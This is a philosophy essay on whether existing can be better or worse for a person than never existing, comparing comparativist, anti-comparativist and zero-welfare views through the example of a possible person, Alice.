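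Bykvist develops the idea by distinguishing absolute benefits and harms from comparative ones. An absolute harm puts a person in a state that is bad for her, while a comparative harm makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been. In ordinary life, one can occur without the other. If treatment reduces a dying cancer patient's pain without ending it, she gets a comparative benefit, but her state is still bad. Someone who has to cause another person severe pain, and chooses the mildest pain available, does absolute harm even though no alternative would have been better for the victim. So there are harms without a better alternative even outside cases of creating people, and the Miserable life can be such a harm too.

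Broome was dissatisfied with this use of "good". If "good for Alice" doesn't mean "better for Alice than something else", it needs another meaning, and the most likely one he found in Parfit was "better than an empty life", a life with no good or bad things in it. Broome then imagined a person who is unconscious throughout her life. Her life is empty, so on this account it is neither good nor bad. Yet we can sensibly ask whether it would have been better if she had never lived, and a plausible answer is yes. Broome concluded that we should call the good and bad things in a life its wellbeing, which has a natural zero, and leave open whether a life with zero wellbeing is a good or a bad thing to have in the world.

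Broome's objection is mostly about the word. Parfit can adopt Broome's vocabulary and still draw the distinction he wanted, since he can say that Alice's wellbeing is positive in Full life and negative in Miserable life. But the objection does help in interpreting the numbers in the example. On this view, Hard life's total of 5 means that it is a little better for Alice than fifty blank years would be, not that it is 5 better for her than Never born.

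### Alice's ranking and its gaps

A personal ranking orders outcomes by how good they are for one person. If we go by total welfare, an anti-comparativist ranks Alice's lives as everyone else does, with Full life best for her, followed by Early death, Hard life and Miserable life. There is a gap between Never born and each of these lives, meaning that neither outcome in the pair is better for her and the two are not equally good. A guardian who has only this ranking would need another rule to choose between a life for Alice and no life.

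A gap can't be a tie. Suppose that Never born were exactly as good for Alice as Early death, and exactly as good for her as Full life. Two things that are each exactly as good as a third are exactly as good as each other, so Early death and Full life would be equally good for her. They aren't, because Full life has the higher total. So Never born can't tie with both, though neither is better for her than Never born. The argument also works for someone who goes by averages.

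In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) applied this test to whole populations. He compared a world of four people with two worlds that each add a fifth person, who is better off in one than in the other. If adding her were always exactly as good as not adding her, it would make no difference how well off she was.

The test does not rule out a tie between never existing and one particular level of life, such as a total of zero. Anti-comparativists also reject this tie, but they need the "equally good" version of Broome's argument to do so.

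More familiar choices also have gaps. Broome's example is the student whom Jean-Paul Sartre described, torn between looking after his mother in France and leaving to join the Free French Forces. Plausibly neither option is better, and they are not equal either, because a slightly better posting in the army would not make leaving the better option. A large enough improvement presumably would. In Alice's case no improvement is large enough. Raising her total from −10 to 30, or even to 3,000, leaves the same gap between her life and Never born.

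This view is hardest to accept for the worst lives. Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, considers a person whose life contains nothing but suffering. It seems that we should prefer, for her sake, that she had never existed, and if so, it is hard to deny that never existing would have been better for her. Nebel explores a mixed view, on which never existing is better for a person than a bad life but incomparable with any good one.

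Bykvist answers that never existing can have preventive value. A vaccine is usually good because it prevents illness, and Never born similarly prevents the ten units of misery in Miserable life. Somebody who cares about Alice can want to prevent that misery without thinking that she would be better off unborn. Bykvist denies that preventing it benefits her, because nobody could ever enjoy the benefit. But Never born also prevents everything good in Full life, which counts against it. A guardian who went by preventive value would rank Never born above Miserable life and below Full life, as a comparativist would. The dispute may therefore make no difference to what the guardian does in those two comparisons.

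The view also implies an awkward jump between a very short life and no life at all. If Alice's life is going to be miserable, a shorter one is better for her: a bad decade totals −2, and a single bad day is better still. It would be odd if every cut were an improvement for her except the last, which leaves no life. Pummer makes a similar point about good lives in *The Worseness of Nonexistence*. He imagines something that lasts for one second and barely qualifies as a person, and something almost identical that barely falls short. Each would have gone on to eighty good years if nothing had destroyed it. The anti-comparativist can say that the person lost eighty good years, but that nobody lost anything in the other case. Lengthening the possible life makes this difference in loss as large as we like, while the physical difference stays tiny.

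Pummer admits that not everyone finds this implausible, and his argument depends on the premise that a death after one second is a very great loss. Nebel reports that many people think very early deaths are not so bad for those who die. If they are right, the jump shrinks for good lives. But Nebel also finds it plausible that a very early death greatly benefits someone who would otherwise have suffered for decades, and in that case the jump remains for miserable lives.

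### Future Bliss or Hell

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe a case that many regard as a decisive problem. Present people can bring about either of two futures, which are equally good for them. In one, all future people have excellent lives, and in the other, they all have hellish lives. The two futures contain the same number of people, but no future person exists in both.

The first future is clearly better, but anti-comparativism implies that it is better for nobody. It isn't better for the blissful people, because they would otherwise never have existed, or for the people in hell, because they don't exist in it. Nor is it better for the people who are already alive, because they do equally well either way.

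To conclude that the blissful future is not better, we need another premise, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call the Person Affecting Restriction. Under this restriction, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for at least one individual who exists in one of them. The two futures are then either equally good or have a gap between them. Without the restriction, the blissful future could still be better even though it is better for nobody, because anti-comparativism is only a claim about what is better *for* people.

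Some philosophers hold both views. The combination is attractive because it offers a way to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population with wonderful lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. If existence is never better for anyone, the larger population is not better for the people in it, so under the restriction it is not better at all. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz attribute the restriction to Heyd and Narveson. Narveson also holds that we have a duty not to inflict misery, so he can still say that present people should not choose the hellish future. But that is a judgment about an act, and an optimizer that only ranks outcomes could not use it.

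Broome and Parfit avoid the problem by rejecting the restriction. Parfit later wrote that, if more people are going to exist, most of us would think it better if they were the people whose lives would be more worth living. This would be better even though never existing would not have been worse for those people.

### Judging the addition impersonally

If the blissful future is better for nobody, a defender of this position has to explain what makes it better. Broome answers that we can compare whole worlds impersonally, asking whether it is better that Alice lives than that she never lives, without asking whether it is better for her. As Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe his theory, there is a level of lifetime wellbeing at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding someone above that level improves the world, and adding someone below it worsens it. Vallentyne,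 in *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, notes that Broome's level is positive and somewhat vague.

This handles Future Bliss or Hell easily. If each added person contributes her welfare minus the level *c*, then adding *n* people contributes *n*(*y* − *c*) if each has welfare *y*, and *n*(*z* − *c*) if each has welfare *z*. The difference is *n*(*y* − *z*), which doesn't depend on *c*, so people who disagree about where the level lies can still agree that bliss is better than hell.

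Narveson would not have accepted this kind of judgement. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart said he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy beings. Narveson replied that this preference was a matter of taste, with no more moral significance than a liking for large families. But a preference for bliss over hell is much harder to call a matter of taste.

Broome paid a price for his answer. Most of us feel that adding a person with a decent life is neutral, and not just at one exact level. Narveson's slogan, which Broome quotes, was that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The improvement test shows that such a range of neutral levels would have to consist of gaps. Broome argued that impersonal value can't have gaps of this kind without becoming what he called greedy:

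1. Start with a world in which a man lives to eighty.
2. Add a woman whose welfare is in the neutral range. The new world is not worse than the original.
3. Now shorten the man's life to sixty, and raise the woman's welfare, still within the range, by more than enough to make up for it. This is an improvement on step 2, so the result is not worse than the original either.

Yet compared with the original world, the man has lost twenty years, and the only other change is the addition of the woman, which is supposed to be neutral but has cancelled out his loss. Broome thought that, on a larger scale, we could no longer say that global warming is bad because it will kill tens of millions of people, since it will also change who is born, and that change could cancel out the badness of the deaths. He found this absurd and concluded that there is at most one neutral level.

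In that case, nearly every change in population is good or bad, and we have to count it. Economists who estimate the value of road safety, for example, would have to include the descendants of the people whose lives it saves, which they almost never do. Broome allowed that a couple may have no duty to have a child, even if having one would be better.

An author with an objective about Alice might hope to use these impersonal judgements to fill the gaps in her ranking. The table shows the result if the neutral level were a total of 10.

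| Outcome | Total welfare | Compared with Never born, for Alice | Compared with Never born, impersonally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full life | 30 | gap | better by 20 |
| Early death | 24 | gap | better by 14 |
| Hard life | 5 | gap | worse by 5 |
| Miserable life | −10 | gap | worse by 20 |

The last column gives a complete ranking, but it ranks by impersonal value rather than by what is good for Alice. It puts Hard life below Never born even though every decade of Hard life is worth having for her. A guardian who prevented that life because of this ranking would be acting for the sake of the world rather than for Alice's.

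## The view that a world without her can be worse for her

Broome argued that Full life can't be better for Alice than Never born, because nothing would have been worse for her if she had never lived. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree that nothing would have been worse for her. They still hold that Full life is better for her than Never born, and that Never born is worse for her than Full life.

### Two states and a person

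On their account, "better for" is a relation between two states of affairs and a person. They assume that a relation can hold only if everything it relates exists, which is the part of serious actualism that covers relations. States of affairs are abstract and exist whether or not they obtain, much as a plan for a house exists even if nobody builds it. Alice, a concrete person, exists only in some outcomes.

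Suppose that Alice is living the Full life. Then Alice exists, and so do the two states, her having that life and her never existing, so the "better for" relation can hold between the three. If Full life is better for her than Never born, then Never born is worse for her than Full life, because "worse" is the reverse of "better". If Never born had come about, the two states would still have existed, but Alice would not, so the relation could not have held. Never born is therefore worse for Alice, but it would not have been worse for her if it had come about.

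The philosopher Nils Holtug once suggested that existing can be better for a person even though never existing is not worse for her, since she has no properties in a world where she does not exist. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz replied in *Better to be than not to be?* (2012) that this confuses "is worse for" with "would be worse for", and that the logic of comparison does not need to change. Holtug later adopted a view like theirs.

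Their distinction seems to clash with ordinary speech. The philosopher Melinda Roberts writes that it would have been better for a person called Nora, whose life is bad, never to have existed, and this doesn't sound absurd. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain that a speaker who uses "would have been better" states that one outcome is better for Nora than another and implies that the better one didn't happen. The speaker makes no claim about what would be true if it had. The sentence becomes absurd only when someone adds that condition, as in "never existing would have been better for Nora, if she had never existed".

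### The two subjunctive principles

Broome's argument relies on Bykvist's Accessibility or something like it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz state two versions of such a principle, each of which they also apply to "worse" and "equally good":

- **Subjunctive Connection 1.** A is better for a person than B only if B would be worse for her than A if B came about.
- **Subjunctive Connection 2.** If the person exists in both outcomes, the same condition applies. If she exists in A but not in B, A can be better for her even though B would not be worse for her if it came about.

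Subjunctive Connection 1 is close to Accessibility, and Broome's argument works if we accept it. Subjunctive Connection 2 does not let us infer "Never born would have been worse for Alice if it had come about" from "Never born is worse for Alice", because its second clause allows the latter to be true without the former. Its first clause still allows this everyday inference when Alice exists in both outcomes.

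The reason to reject Subjunctive Connection 1 comes from the three-term account, which predicts that the connection will fail in exactly those worlds where the person does not exist. The second clause states only a possibility, so it provides no independent reason to reject the connection.

In 2012 they admitted that their view has a drawback, since it departs from how people normally use these words. Johan Brännmark thought they had understated the drawback. If someone says that a medicine lowers her blood pressure, she implies something about what would happen if she stopped taking it, and Brännmark pointed out that this sort of link is found throughout our language and thought. They agreed that an exception to it was worrying but didn't think it showed that their account was wrong. In their favor, the patient exists whether or not she takes the medicine, so the example is no evidence about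 cases in which she doesn't exist.

### What a guardian angel would prefer

Even if existing can be better or worse for Alice than never existing, we need to know when it is. We can compare two lives she might have by her welfare in each, but she has no welfare level if she is never born. Defining "better for" as "has higher welfare in" would therefore rule out the comparison. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this definition the Welfare Level Connection, and they reject it. They accept that an outcome is better for a person if she has higher welfare in it, but deny that it is better for her only if she does.

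They propose instead that we imagine Alice's guardian angel, who cares only about her interests. Between two outcomes that contain Alice, the angel prefers the one in which she has more welfare. The angel also prefers Never born to Miserable life, and any life with positive welfare to Never born. If we go by totals, the ranking is complete. From best to worst for Alice, the order is Full life, Early death, Hard life, Never born and Miserable life.

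The angel has to be partial to Alice because an impartial benevolent observer judges by what is good overall, which can differ from what is good for Alice even when nobody else's interests are at stake. For example, prioritarians give extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off, so their ranking of risky prospects for Alice may differ from a ranking by how good those prospects are for her.

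Alice's own preferences don't determine which world is better for her either. Rabinowicz once suggested that one world is better for a person than another if she prefers it, but he and Arrhenius now consider this unsatisfactory. Bykvist objects that people's desires often concern others. Alice might wish she had never been born because her brother would then have had more of their parents' attention, but this doesn't show that Never born is better for *her*.

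The angel's preference for Never born over Miserable life shows that Never born is better *for Alice* only if preferring something for her sake is connected to its being better for her. Bykvist can agree that someone who cares about Alice would have this preference, because he thinks that preventing misery has value even when it benefits nobody.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also suggest such a connection as an analysis of "better for", on which A is better for a person than B if and only if one ought to prefer A to B for her sake. This is a fitting-attitude account, which explains value by the attitudes we ought to have. They credit this version to Stephen Darwall, who held that what is good for someone is what we should want for him insofar as we care for him.

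The analysis may be circular. If preferring Full life "for Alice's sake" means preferring it insofar as one cares only about what is better for Alice, the analysis explains "better for Alice" in terms of itself. But if "for Alice's sake" has an independent meaning, the analysis may give wrong answers. Perhaps feeling sorrow at other people's suffering makes someone a better person, and we ought to want that for Alice for her own sake, even though it isn't obvious that the sorrow is *good* for her.

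They are inclined to accept the circularity. A circular analysis can still be informative, they say, because it shows people who already have both concepts how the two are related. This is fair, but such an analysis does not settle this dispute. Someone who already thinks that Full life is better for Alice than Never born learns how to express that thought without assigning her a welfare level in Never born. An anti-comparativist can accept the same analysis and deny that we ought to prefer either outcome for her sake, and nothing in the analysis shows that this is a mistake.

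Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, raise a further difficulty for any view that compares outcomes without giving each of them a value. They argue that one thing is better for someone than another only if both have value for her, just as one thing is taller than another only if both have height. They are criticising Ingmar Persson's view that things can be better or worse for merely possible people, but the point applies here too.

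Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could answer with the interpretation of preference in their 2012 paper, where preferring A to B means favouring A to a higher degree. This includes favouring A while being indifferent to B. On this interpretation, the angel has an attitude to Never born for Alice's sake, and we could take that attitude to give Never born a neutral value for her. Bykvist calls a related view "shifty neutrality", because never existing is neutral for her only in worlds where she exists. The neutral value would not be a welfare level, since Alice does not exist in Never born and so has no welfare level there.

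In 2012 they used the analysis to define welfare, so that Alice has positive welfare in an outcome if she exists there and the outcome is better for her than never existing. On this definition, Hard life's total of 5 implies that Hard life is better for her than Never born. On Broome's way of measuring, it implies only that Hard life is better than a blank life. So we can't cite the positive total as evidence against an anti-comparativist without first agreeing on what it measures.

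### Whether only what happens can be good for her

Erik Carlson objected to the use of abstract states. The state *Alice's having a full life* exists even if she dies at thirty, so its mere existence does nothing for her. Surely the state's obtaining is what is good for her. But her having a life and her never existing can't both obtain. If "better for" relates the obtaining of one state to the obtaining of another, one of the two is always missing, so Full life can't be better for her than Never born.

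Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this objection would rule out nearly every comparison of value. Full life and Early death can't both obtain either, yet everyone agrees that we can compare them.

We can repair the familiar comparisons, though not those with Never born, by comparing degrees of goodness. We could say that the obtaining of Full life would have a higher *degree* of goodness for Alice than the obtaining of Early death would. Degrees are abstract, so both degrees can exist together. But the obtaining of Never born would have no degree of goodness for her, because she would not exist. This repair keeps all the ordinary comparisons and loses only the disputed ones, which is what an anti-comparativist wants.

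Arrhenius and Rabinowicz notice this and answer that the repair derives comparisons from degrees of goodness, while many philosophers, especially those influenced by measurement theory, derive degrees from comparisons. Rabenberg (2024) would give them some support. In *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone*, he argues that outcomes never have non-comparative value for a person, and says that his argument leaves open whether one outcome can be better for her than another. If he is right, there are no degrees of goodness for Alice on which to base the repair.

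Their own solution is that abstract states can be valuable without adding value to the world. A state adds value only to a world in which it obtains, but we can still judge it worth wanting beforehand. This is plausible for plans. A doctor compares two treatments before either happens, so she is comparing possibilities. Bykvist also takes abstract states to be what is good or bad for people, and observes that otherwise never existing could, by definition, have no value for anyone. So Carlson's objection doesn't refute the three-term account, though it shows that the account depends on taking comparisons as basic.

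### An argument that may prove too much

Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence*, think that both sides have conceded too much to Broome's argument. They call it the Metaphysical Argument and reconstruct it from two premises:

1. **Limited Invariance.** If A could be better for a person than B, then it would be better for her both if A obtained and if B obtained.
2. **Ontological Commitment.** Necessarily, if A is better for a person than B, then she exists.

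The premises together imply that A can be better for someone than B only if she exists in both. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the first premise and keep the second, while Greaves and Cusbert reject the second.

They test the premises on Connie, who does not exist in the actual world but would have a welfare of 20 in outcome A and 10 in outcome B. Comparativists and anti-comparativists normally agree that A is better for Connie than B. But the second premise implies that this is false in the actual world, because Connie does not exist there. If such comparisons never vary from world to world, it must also be false in A and B, where she does exist. The same reasoning applies to anyone who might not have existed, so no outcome could ever be better than another for any such person, which is absurd.

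This conclusion requires invariance across *all* worlds, but the Metaphysical Argument assumes it only for the two worlds being compared. Greaves and Cusbert say that any reason to believe the limited principle is equally a reason to believe the full one. But Bykvist's reason for Accessibility seems to support only the limited one. His reason was that to gain is to be better off than one would otherwise have been, and this concerns only the outcome that happens and its alternative. A third world without Connie has no bearing on whether she gains by getting A instead of B. An anti-comparativist could therefore accept both premises, say that A is better for Connie than B only in worlds that contain her, and avoid the absurd result.

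Greaves and Cusbert call a view "variantist" if it lets such comparisons hold in some worlds and fail in others. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are comparativist variantists. Greaves and Cusbert find no terrible internal flaw in variantism, but they think it is unmotivated once we see that a comparison can hold in a world where the person does not exist.

They argue for this by reanalysing "better for". If a father tells his daughter, who has never eaten beans, that beans are good for her, he means roughly that her health would improve if she ate them. Similarly, "Full life is better for Alice than Never born" would mean that the way things would go for her in Full life is better than the way they would go for her in Never born. They call these ways "lives" and treat them as properties. The comparison then relates two properties and not Alice herself, so it can be true in a world without her, because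 properties exist there too.

This Lives Account needs a "null life" to represent never being born. The name is awkward because nobody can live a null life. The account requires only that never being born is one way things might have gone for Alice. Greaves and Cusbert say that having a null life is just having the property of not existing. A strict serious actualist denies that there is such a property for her to have, and would have to treat the null life as a description of her absence.

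The Lives Account has a logical drawback. From "exercise is better for Krister than binge drinking" it seems to follow that there is someone for whom exercise is better than binge drinking. On this account, that doesn't follow if "someone" means an actual person, since a similar sentence could be true of Connie. The inference becomes valid again if we add that Krister exists. This is a small nuisance for everyday purposes, because we nearly always know that the person we're talking about exists.

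The Lives Account doesn't determine whether Full life is better for Alice than Never born. That depends on whether a null life ranks above or below other lives or is incomparable with them. Greaves and Cusbert regard this as a question for ethics, and they lean towards different answers. They suspect that many anti-comparativists rely on a different argument, which combines the Welfare Level Connection with the claim that nobody has a welfare level where she does not exist. This argument doesn't lead to the absurd result about Connie, but they think it begs the question, because a comparativist already denies one of its premises. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, for example, deny the Welfare Level Connection.

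### A verdict that depends on where one stands

On the variantist view, Alice's ranking is available in every world that contains her, but not in Never born. This matters when we use the ranking to judge outcomes overall.

Suppose everyone except Alice is equally well off in Miserable life and Never born. Under the Person Affecting Restriction, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. If Never born actually happens, it is better for nobody, so it is not the better outcome. If Miserable life had happened instead, Alice would have existed and Never born would have been better for her. So Never born could be the better outcome only if it didn't happen.

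Arrhenius (2015), in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, avoids this by adapting Holtug's proposal so that A is better than B only if A would be better for someone who would exist if A or B obtained. We can then use the ranking that Alice would have in Miserable life even if she never lives, so the verdict no longer depends on which outcome is actual. Greaves and Cusbert describe similar principles and doubt that needing them is a significant drawback for variantists.

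Bykvist and Campbell use the same kind of conditional to answer Persson, who argued that a reason to create someone for her own good "dissolves" if we don't act on it. They reply that the reason can be based on what would be true if we acted, namely that someone would exist with a good life. That fact is available to us whether or not we act.

If Broome's neutral level were a total of 10, adding Alice with the Hard life would make the world worse by 5. The repaired restriction rules out that judgement, because adding her would not be worse for Alice or for anyone else.

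Someone might try to protect the neutral level by building it into Alice's own ranking, so that a life between 0 and 10 is neither better nor worse for her than Never born. Arrhenius objects that we could not then rank outcomes with different possible children. Suppose we must create either Alice with a total of 8 or Clara with a total of 5. Neither outcome would be better for either child, so under the restriction we could not say that the outcome with the higher welfare is better. He also thinks the most natural meaning of "positive welfare" is "better for her than not existing", which rules out the proposal.

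Comparativism also makes it harder to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 50. Raising each of them to 51 and adding 10,000 people with a welfare of 1 is better for the original people and, if existing with positive welfare is better than never existing, for the new people too. Under a principle Arrhenius calls Subjunctive Weak Pareto, this change is an improvement because it would be better for everyone who would exist in either outcome. Giving all 10,100 people a welfare of 2 then looks like another improvement, since it raises the total from 15,100 to 20,200 and makes everyone equal. If both changes are improvements, the large population with lives barely worth living is better than the small one with excellent lives. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say that we could treat this as a reason to doubt comparativism, an argument for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion,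 or a reason to be cautious about the Pareto principle.

### Three ways to read an objective

An author who accepts the variantist view and tells an optimizer to do what is best for Alice must also specify which world's ranking to use. The optimizer could use the ranking that holds when it chooses, the one that holds in the outcome it reaches, or one the author fixed at design time. The table shows the results for a planner who acts before Alice is conceived.

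| Outcome reached | Ranking that holds when the planner chooses | Ranking that holds in the outcome reached | Ranking fixed at design time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full life | none | nothing would have been better for her | first |
| Early death | none | Full life would have been better for her | second |
| Hard life | none | Full life and Early death would have been better for her | third |
| Never born | none | none, so no complaint | fourth |
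| Miserable life | none | all the others would have been better for her | fifth |

The ranking that holds at the time of choice is easy to use while Alice is alive. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say that a person exists only insofar as she is alive, so before her conception there is no Alice to complete the relation. It wouldn't help the planner to count her as existing if she lives at any time, as we did when deciding which outcomes contain her, because whether she ever lives depends on the plan. So the ranking gives Never born a definite place only once Alice exists, and by then no plan can lead to Never born.

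If we judge by the outcome reached, we get an answer for every life, but we can never condemn Never born. We could condemn it only if another outcome were better for Alice by the ranking that holds *in* Never born, and no such ranking holds there, however good the other outcome would have been.

On this reading, there is a complaint against Miserable life, so the planner should avoid creating a miserable Alice but has no reason to create a happy one. Narveson would welcome that result. But there is also a complaint against Early death, even though Alice has thirty excellent years in it. A planner who cared only about avoiding complaints would therefore choose Never born over a plan with a 99% chance of Full life and a 1% chance of Early death.

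A ranking fixed at design time avoids this asymmetry. The author writes down the ranking that holds in worlds with Alice and applies it to every outcome, including Never born. Overcoming Bias' *It Is Good To Exist* takes a similar approach, treating a person as many "selves" spread over times and possible worlds. If those selves agree closely enough about how to weigh worlds that lack some of them, we can say how much the person wants to exist. Bill Hibbard's proposal that an AI should judge the future by the values of people alive now also fixes the standpoint in advance. But what people want may differ from what is good for them, so an author with an objective about Alice's welfare would still need something like the guardian angel.

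Alice's possible selves might also disagree. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe a person who devotes her life to a goal and wants it achieved whether or not she exists to pursue it. Suppose achieving such goals is part of what makes an outcome good for someone. If Alice tries to save a forest in one possible life and to clear it for housing in another, her two selves would rank the same pair of outcomes in opposite orders, and the author would have to choose between the two rankings.

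To fix the ranking, the author also needs some way to pick out Alice at design time. If her parents have not yet conceived her, the author has to use a description, as Greaves and Cusbert do when they say that "Connie" is short for "the person who occupies a certain place in these worlds". A description such as "this couple's first child" might fit one child if the couple conceives in March and a different one if they conceive in April.

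On the variantist view, a program that puts Never born fourth in its finished ranking applies a standard from worlds with Alice to a world in which nothing is better or worse for her. On the Lives Account, this placement is a comparison that still holds in Never born, if null lives rank below lives with positive welfare and above lives with negative welfare.

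## The view that she has zero welfare where she does not exist

The guardian angel ranks Never born above Miserable life and below Alice's other lives without giving it a number. The zero rule keeps this order and gives Never born a welfare score of zero, so Full life is 30 better for Alice than Never born, and Never born is 10 better for her than Miserable life. A planner who faces risk needs these distances. If a plan has an even chance of leading to Full life or to Miserable life, its expected welfare for Alice is half of 30 plus half of −10, which is 10. The zero rule therefore ranks the plan above Never born, whereas the order alone doesn't determine how the two compare.

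### Nora's empty set

Roberts (2003), in *Can it ever be better never to have existed at all?*, was answering Broome's claim that existing can't be better or worse for anyone than never existing. Her argument about Nora, the person with a bad life, has four steps:

1. In an outcome where Nora does not exist, she has no properties at all.
2. All the properties she has there, "that empty set", add up to zero welfare.
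3. Her actual welfare is below zero.
4. So it would have been better for her never to have existed.

The second step relies on the convention that an empty sum is zero. This is correct arithmetic, but it doesn't imply that anyone has that total. Deposits into a bank account that was never opened also sum to zero, but there is no account to have a zero balance. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz go further and find the argument contradictory, because Roberts denies that the absent Nora has any properties and then gives her one, zero welfare.

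### Adler's rule for comparing policies

The legal scholar Matthew Adler reached the same number from a practical problem. Adler (2009), in *Future Generations*, ranks the outcomes of public policies by adding up a value for each person:

w(x) = g(u₁(x)) + g(u₂(x)) + … + g(u_N(x))

Here uᵢ(x) is the welfare of person *i* in outcome *x*. The function g rises with welfare, but more and more slowly, so a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. This works if the same people exist in every outcome. Adler used an example with three people and three outcomes to show what can go wrong if different people exist in different outcomes.

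| Person | Outcome x | Outcome y | Outcome z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Jane | does not exist | 1 | 4 |
| Sally | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose we ignore Jane whenever we compare an outcome that contains her with one that doesn't. Then y is better than x, because Henry gains. Outcome z is better than y, because Jane gains more than Henry loses and starts out worse off. But x is better than z, because Henry does better in x and we are ignoring Jane again, so the ranking is circular.

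If we give Jane a zero in x, the circle disappears, and z comes first, followed by y and x. Any other fixed number would also remove the circle. With a 9, for example, x would come first. The example is therefore a reason to give Jane some number, but choosing zero needs a separate defence.

Adler defended this view with a thought experiment about what he called extended preferences. We imagine fully informed, rational and self-interested people and ask whether they would rather live a particular person's entire life or not exist. A life they would choose over nonexistence has positive welfare, and one they would refuse has negative welfare. Adler built the scale so that zero marks the boundary between the two, which gives nonexistence a welfare of zero. He needed this comparison even for policies that don't affect who exists, since the scale has to have a zero.

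He embraced the rule "tentatively", warned that his analysis "might well founder on closer inspection", and left open whose preferences should count when different people exist in different outcomes.

### Whether an absent person can have a level of zero

The main objection to Roberts is that a person must exist to have zero welfare, because having zero welfare is a way of faring. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz put it, "Wellbeing presupposes being." Bykvist and Campbell compare welfare with temperature. A thing at zero degrees has a temperature, which we can compare with warmer and colder ones. Something with no temperature isn't at zero degrees, even though it too is neither above nor below zero.

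Feit (2015), in *Comparative Harm, Creation and Death*, nevertheless argued that there is "a good sense" in which actual people have zero welfare in outcomes where they do not exist. *Well-Being without Being?* (Carlson and Johansson 2017) sets out his reasoning before criticising it. If we assume for simplicity that welfare consists of pleasure and pain, a living person can have zero welfare either because her pleasures and pains balance or because she feels neither. Having pleasures and pains that balance requires her to exist, but feeling neither seems to require only that it is not the case that she is pleased and not the case that she is in pain. Both conditions hold at Never born. Feit concluded that "Alice's welfare is zero" is true *at* Never born, though not *in* it.

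Feit accepts that absent people have no properties, so his argument does not conflict with serious actualism. Adams's procedure makes "Alice's welfare is zero" false at Never born if the sentence simply attributes a property to her, but true if it is only shorthand for denying that she has pleasure and denying that she has pain. The dispute is therefore about whether zero welfare is anything more than the absence of pleasure and pain.

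Carlson and Johansson think that having neither positive nor negative welfare may imply having zero welfare only if the person exists. We can't test this on living people, because they all exist. Other scales suggest that existence matters. Michael Jackson has had neither assets nor debts since he died, but it would be odd to call him poorer than most Americans and richer than some. Carlson and Johansson found no clear example of a scale on which a person would have been at zero, rather than off the scale, if she had never existed.

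Another problem is that Feit's reasoning gives a shoe zero welfare, since it never feels pleasure or pain. Anyone having a good day is then better off than a shoe. Feit thought this was at most a minor drawback. For those who find it unacceptable, he suggested that only things that *could* have had positive or negative welfare can have zero welfare. But if welfare depends entirely on mental states, an unborn Alice and a shoe are exactly alike, since neither has any mental states, and it is hard to see why one should have a welfare level and the other none.

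Their best objection drops the assumption about pleasure and pain. According to objective-list theories, welfare consists of having certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge. On some versions, a person who has none of these goods has negative welfare. "Alice has no friends" and "Alice has no knowledge" are true at Never born, so Feit's method would give her negative welfare there, which is absurd. Defenders of these theories can reply that friendlessness is bad only for someone who exists. But then a lack of pleasure and pain should also give someone zero welfare only if she exists. Feit's method seems to yield zero only because he applied it to a theory on which having neither pleasure nor pain counts as zero welfare.

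### A zero that an evaluator enters

Someone who evaluates outcomes could enter a zero for Alice in Never born without believing that she has any welfare level there. This claim is much weaker than Feit's, and the objection about bearers does not apply to it. The zero would be like the one a teacher enters for a missed exam, which lets the teacher work out a final grade without showing that the pupil knows nothing. But the evaluator still has to explain why the entry is zero and not some other number.

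Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, gives an explanation of this kind. He defines a person's "history" in an outcome as everything about her life there that bears on her welfare. Never existing is not a history, so it can't itself be ranked among histories. But some possible history of Alice's, which Adler calls a zero history, might be exactly as good for her as never existing. Perhaps a life of five decades at 0 would be one. Alice has a welfare level in that life because she exists in it, and Adler assigns her the same level in Never born. He calls this an indirect definition of the level of nonexistence.

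Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold a similar position. They think Roberts was wrong to assign a level of welfare to a person who never exists. But they also think that a life at one particular level of welfare is equivalent to never existing, and that this is enough to make lives above that level better for a person than never existing, and lives below it worse.

The explanation depends on comparativism. If no life is exactly as good for Alice as Never born, she has no zero history whose welfare level could be assigned to Never born. An anti-comparativist can still assign zero for another reason. Adler pointed out in 2009 that someone who judges outcomes impersonally might also use the number. The arithmetic is the same, but this zero does not place Never born in Alice's personal ranking.

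Even a well-founded assignment of zero welfare can cause trouble if we treat it as an ordinary welfare level. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve report Bykvist's worry that if we treat possible people who never exist like existing people with zero welfare, there is a "staggering" amount of unnoticed inequality. Suppose Alice and her brother both have a welfare of 30. They are equally well off, but if we assign zero to each sibling their parents might have had, there is inequality between the two of them and those possible siblings.

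Adler accepts such a consequence in a 2024 article. One of the article's principles is that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that the total stays the same and the first person remains better off. Adler extends this principle to people who exist in only one of the outcomes. Suppose Alice's brother has 30 and she does not exist. The principle then implies that an outcome in which he has 20 and she exists with 10 is better, just as it would be if she had existed with zero in the first outcome. Someone who assigns Alice zero only to compare outcomes for her need not accept this.

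### Who could have the zero

For Alice to really have zero welfare in Never born, there would have to be something there that has a welfare level, and that level would have to be zero. Meeting the first condition doesn't guarantee the second. In *Ostrich Actualism*, Warmke discusses Parfit's claim that there was, in a wide sense of "there was", a possible palace that Christopher Wren designed to replace the burnt Palace of Whitehall, although nobody built it. Even if Parfit was right, the palace was not zero metres tall. If it had any height, it was presumably the height shown in Wren's drawings.

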